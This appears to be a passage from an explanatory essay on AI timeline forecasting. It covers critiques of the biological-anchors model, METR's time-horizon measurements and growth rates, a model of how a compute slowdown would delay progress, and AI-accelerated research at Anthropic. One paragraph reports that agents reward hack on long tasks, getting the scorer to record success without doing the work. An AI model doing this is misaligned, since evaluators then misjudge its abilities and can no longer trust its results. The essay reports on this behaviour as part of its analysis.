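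That adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain a year, still far below threefold. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while efficiency on harder tasks was rising much faster. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of sixfold a year would make the error even larger.

Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting a few inputs was enough to produce a forecast many people now find plausible: when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for artificial general intelligence. This supports the model less than it seems to, because agreement with current opinion does not show that the forecast is right. Algorithmic efficiency is also hard to measure independently, because researchers usually infer it from the improvement that extra computing does not explain. If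 AI improves faster than expected for any reason, such as better training data, the estimate of algorithmic progress rises. The corrected model then fits recent progress partly because that progress was used to estimate its inputs.

A wider range for this input would have helped in 2020. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticized the model in 2022 for using single values for the halving time of computing prices and for algorithmic progress, the rates that convert the computing requirement into a date. The model gave the requirement itself a distribution spanning many powers of ten, but because it allowed no uncertainty in these rates, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates that Alexander now describes as the middle of current opinion.

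### Whether biology can date AI at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He divides the question into three parts: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. He argues that only the first can be graphed neatly, and that the third is almost entirely unknown, which is enough to ruin the forecast.

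He argues that brains and machines use computing in very different ways, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone can see that chips and neurons use energy differently. In his view, comparing operations seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use them. Averaging several such comparisons does not help if they all share the same flaw.

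Yudkowsky also expected estimates based on current methods to tend to be too high, because people learn more over time and the least computation known to be enough to build AI can only fall. He also mocked the forecast by citing "Platt's law", according to which every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report had done by giving 2050.

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had allowed for this. Her model estimates when developers will be able to afford one expensive route to transformative AI. Once they can afford it, they will take it or a cheaper one, so he read the estimate as a soft upper limit on the date. He also thought past forecasts fitted Platt's law only loosely, and his own median forecast was forty years away. Yudkowsky had used Moravec as a warning, but Karnofsky thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of such machines for the 2010s was impressive compared with the common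 view that they were nowhere near.

An upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy approach works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving slightly above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Progress since then supports Karnofsky on this point, although reinforcement learning and long reasoning have changed the method enough that Yudkowsky's exact claim is hard to test.

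A reviewer of the draft report defended the framework on other grounds, comparing it to a climate model. Someone who thinks data are the bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a different rate of progress, and the structure still works. This flexibility helps two people find where they disagree, but it also means that the structure alone rules out very few dates.

The 2026 rejoinder to Alexander agrees with Yudkowsky and explains when rough estimates work. If an estimate multiplies five numbers and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But they can't offset a single number that is wrong by many powers of ten. The rejoinder's example is the evolution anchor, which consists almost entirely of computation by nematodes and has no evident bearing on how hard it is to build AI. It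 argues that a method that produces such a figure casts doubt on the other anchors too.

Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them hardly changes the forecast. He is right about the extremes, which have little weight, but the choice among the three neural-network anchors matters more. In the single-requirement example, moving from the short to the long horizon delays the date by 18 years. The choice matters much less if effective compute really grows 10.7-fold a year, because each tenfold increase then takes about a year. Kurzweil defended his brain estimate with the same argument, which holds only as long as growth stays that fast.

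The rejoinder also calls Yudkowsky the better forecaster, but he gave few checkable dates. According to Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, the closest Yudkowsky came was a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. He was right to expect that 2050 would come to look too late. But the reason he stressed was that a new method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and that has at most partly happened. Most of the error in her forecast came from an input that her model already contained.

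The lifetime anchor is the only one that developers have clearly passed. After adjusting for algorithms improving threefold a year, Grok 4's training used the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's units, ten times that anchor's median, but the world economy has not been transformed. The short-horizon anchor's median is still about 800 times Grok 4's adjusted figure. Some forecasters have kept the model's projection of affordable compute but stopped basing the compute requirement on biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates the requirement from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

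## The time horizon of AI agents

The AI Futures Project takes its task lengths from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's chart of "time horizons" is now probably the most cited exponential in AI forecasting. It tracks AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task in many steps. The chart shows the length of the tasks that agents can complete, so it measures capability itself, unlike a hardware trend.

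### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. In a task of about an hour, the programmer writes a program that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the programmer rewrites a tool for testing financial trades to run on a GPU, aiming to make it 30 times as fast.

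Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, they fitted the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = β × (ln h − ln t).

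Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, x is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 would have an 80 percent chance on a 24-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a ten-hour one.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50 percent chance of success is an average across tasks of similar length, not the chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

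Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Three doubling times from one chart

METR later expanded the set to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, including the first five in the table. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra (2026) wrote after joining METR.

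| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

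The doubling time depends on where the fitted line starts. It is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach a working month, which Kwa and colleagues put at 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6, that takes

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

The last column of the next table applies the same rates to the horizon at 80 percent reliability, which was about 1.5 hours in early 2026.

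| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One month at 50% | One month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 745 days, February 2028 | 1,335 days, October 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 500 days, June 2027 | 890 days, July 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 340 days, January 2027 | 600 days, September 2027 |

Kwa and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the growth rate mattered far more than the starting point. With eight doublings left, a model whose true horizon was half the measured one would reach a one-month horizon only about seven months later, while a doubling time twice as long would add almost five years. The starting point matters much more now than it did then, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, almost the whole distance from 12 hours to a month. If its true horizon was 66 hours, a month was only 1.3 doublings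 away.

### Too few long tasks

The intervals widen because the test has become almost too easy for the best models. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails. The expanded set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

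Agents also sometimes cheat on long tasks by getting the scoring program to register a success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of the scored successes illegitimate. Because there are so few long tasks, how these runs are treated can substantially change a leading model's horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own analysis, which lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

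The human times are uncertain too. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human testers and got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this horizon too low, because the payment scheme encouraged testers to give up early. METR also calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, which probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

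The required reliability affects the time horizon most. In 2025, horizons at 80 percent reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent. According to METR's figures for early 2026, as reported by Metavert, the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent and 1.5 hours at 80 percent, a factor of eight. If the fitted curve stayed accurate at higher reliability levels, the horizon at 99 percent would be nearly a thousand times shorter than at 50 percent, or under a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require far more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

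### Reasons to trust the slope

These problems affect the height of the line more than its slope. A task that is unusually easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together, so the growth rate stays much the same. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

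The trend also fitted models that METR had not used to find it. Kwa and colleagues first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, then wrote 66 very short tasks to test GPT-2 and other early models. Recent models alone, tested without the short tasks, gave a doubling time of 172 days, within the margin of error of the 207 days for the whole period. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days, though Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates for its easiest problems exaggerate the growth.

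Later models have matched or exceeded the trend. If o3's horizon of two hours had doubled every 207 days, the best model of February 2026 would have reached about 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, although the low end of its confidence interval still fits the old trend. But the most aggressive forecasts were too high. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes on the tasks METR was using.

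A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI as they got longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, when horizons doubled every five to six months. From o3 to Opus 4.6, in the harder range, horizons doubled in less than four months. If Fithian is right, the models' underlying ability may have accelerated more than METR's chart shows.

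METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted the data up to 2025 much worse than an exponential. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and nobody can detect a ceiling from early data. But Kwa and colleagues note that an AI that could do everything experts can, and do it reliably enough, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the trend must at some point become steeper than an exponential.

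### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's growth rates depend on which tasks it uses. When it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty. Nobody has a complete list of software work to sample fairly from, so another reasonable set of tasks could give a different rate.

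The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside contractors solve a few real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, mostly because they did not know the code. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and AI agents failed in about 30 attempts. Someone who knew only the maintainer's time would have expected the agents to succeed. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for a capable newcomer, and an experienced employee might do the same work in 20 minutes.

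Most jobs are also messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as changing conditions, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, a model that succeeded half the time on the test tasks would almost never write a good paper. But success on short tasks rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the set. Models reached a given success rate later on messier tasks but improved about as fast, at least up to the scores that METR could test.

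METR's newest results make this less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updates METR's time horizon chart. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities still improve exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models mainly on problems with checkable answers, whereas it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

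Data from inside AI companies show a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. He finds that the tasks agents can handle in real research are much shorter than the trend implies. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short time for measuring a growth rate, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic. Still, these are the only figures of this kind from ordinary work, and they are evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of assignment an employer can give an agent.

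### If computing grows more slowly

The horizon has grown while developers have used more and more computing, and the chart cannot show what would happen if they stopped. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer this. It assumes that

horizon = F(A × C),

where C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and F is some unknown function. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use an amount of computing E:

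yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ.

A positive b means ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^b grow equally fast. Over time, the growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/b times the growth rate of E.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that computing for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. Let γ be the percentage gain in horizon from 1 percent more training compute. Then

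growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth rate of computing.

Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/b, which gives 0.89 for the whole multiplier. The horizon should then grow almost as fast as computing, and for OpenAI's models the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

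To test the constant γ, they compared models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from computing alone. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation, and 95 percent after a correction for how the developers divided computing between model size and data. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. It covers only two families, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains flatten slightly for the largest models.

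The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. If the flattening among the largest models is real, even a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

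The model's most important assumption is that computing power, not the number or skill of researchers, limits the progress of algorithms. This rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms ever faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their forecast to hold only until such a feedback loop begins.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

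METR reported in November 2026 that AI may have begun to speed up its own development. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, it found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It measured this on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research.

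If METR is right, progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, which contradicts a simple reading of the slowdown model. The contradiction is only partial, because the model also counts compute used for experiments, which Anthropic may have expanded. The finding also comes from one company, Anthropic, which had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted, so outsiders cannot check how long the acceleration might last.

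Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they were right, the company's progress only doubled. Most of the extra work therefore either duplicated what others were doing or had to wait for something else, such as computing power for experiments. People may well also overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Forecasts for the next few years and for 2050

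The AI Futures Project extends the horizon trend most directly. In April 2026 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, close to METR's rate since 2023. Its scenario *AI 2027* also assumes that an AI with a long enough coding horizon can replace human programmers, and that such an AI then speeds up AI research, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. He gives what he calls a naive extrapolation, by which AI systems may be less than a year from designing their successors without human help.

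In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Its panel of experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. A group of people with strong forecasting records gave 2047.

A longer required horizon cannot by itself explain this gap. Suppose general AI needed a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, at 80 percent reliability. Reaching that from 1.5 hours would take 13.7 doublings, which would be complete in 2033 even at the slowest of METR's three rates. A forecaster who accepts METR's figures and still expects general AI in 2050 must think either that growth will slow sharply or that a long horizon on software tasks will not bring general ability.

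Both positions are reasonable. The slowdown model shows how flatter spending could delay a milestone by most of a decade, and the results on judgment and on work inside companies suggest that test scores overstate what AI can do elsewhere. To meet the institute's definition, an AI must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single field can delay the date. The AI Futures Project's early steps require only coding and AI research, where developers have the most data and checkable answers.

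Some of the disagreement predates METR's data. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people's expectations for AI depend largely on their beliefs about how technology develops over the long run, which technical knowledge cannot settle. Their earliest example of the accelerating view is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he extrapolated the doubling of coal output into a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A few years of METR's data will not be enough to convince people who remember such forecasts that another acceleration is coming.

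Recent forecasts of benchmark progress have mostly been too low. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. These misses are a good reason to move dates for coding and AI research earlier, but they are much weaker evidence about occupations in which nobody has measured a horizon.
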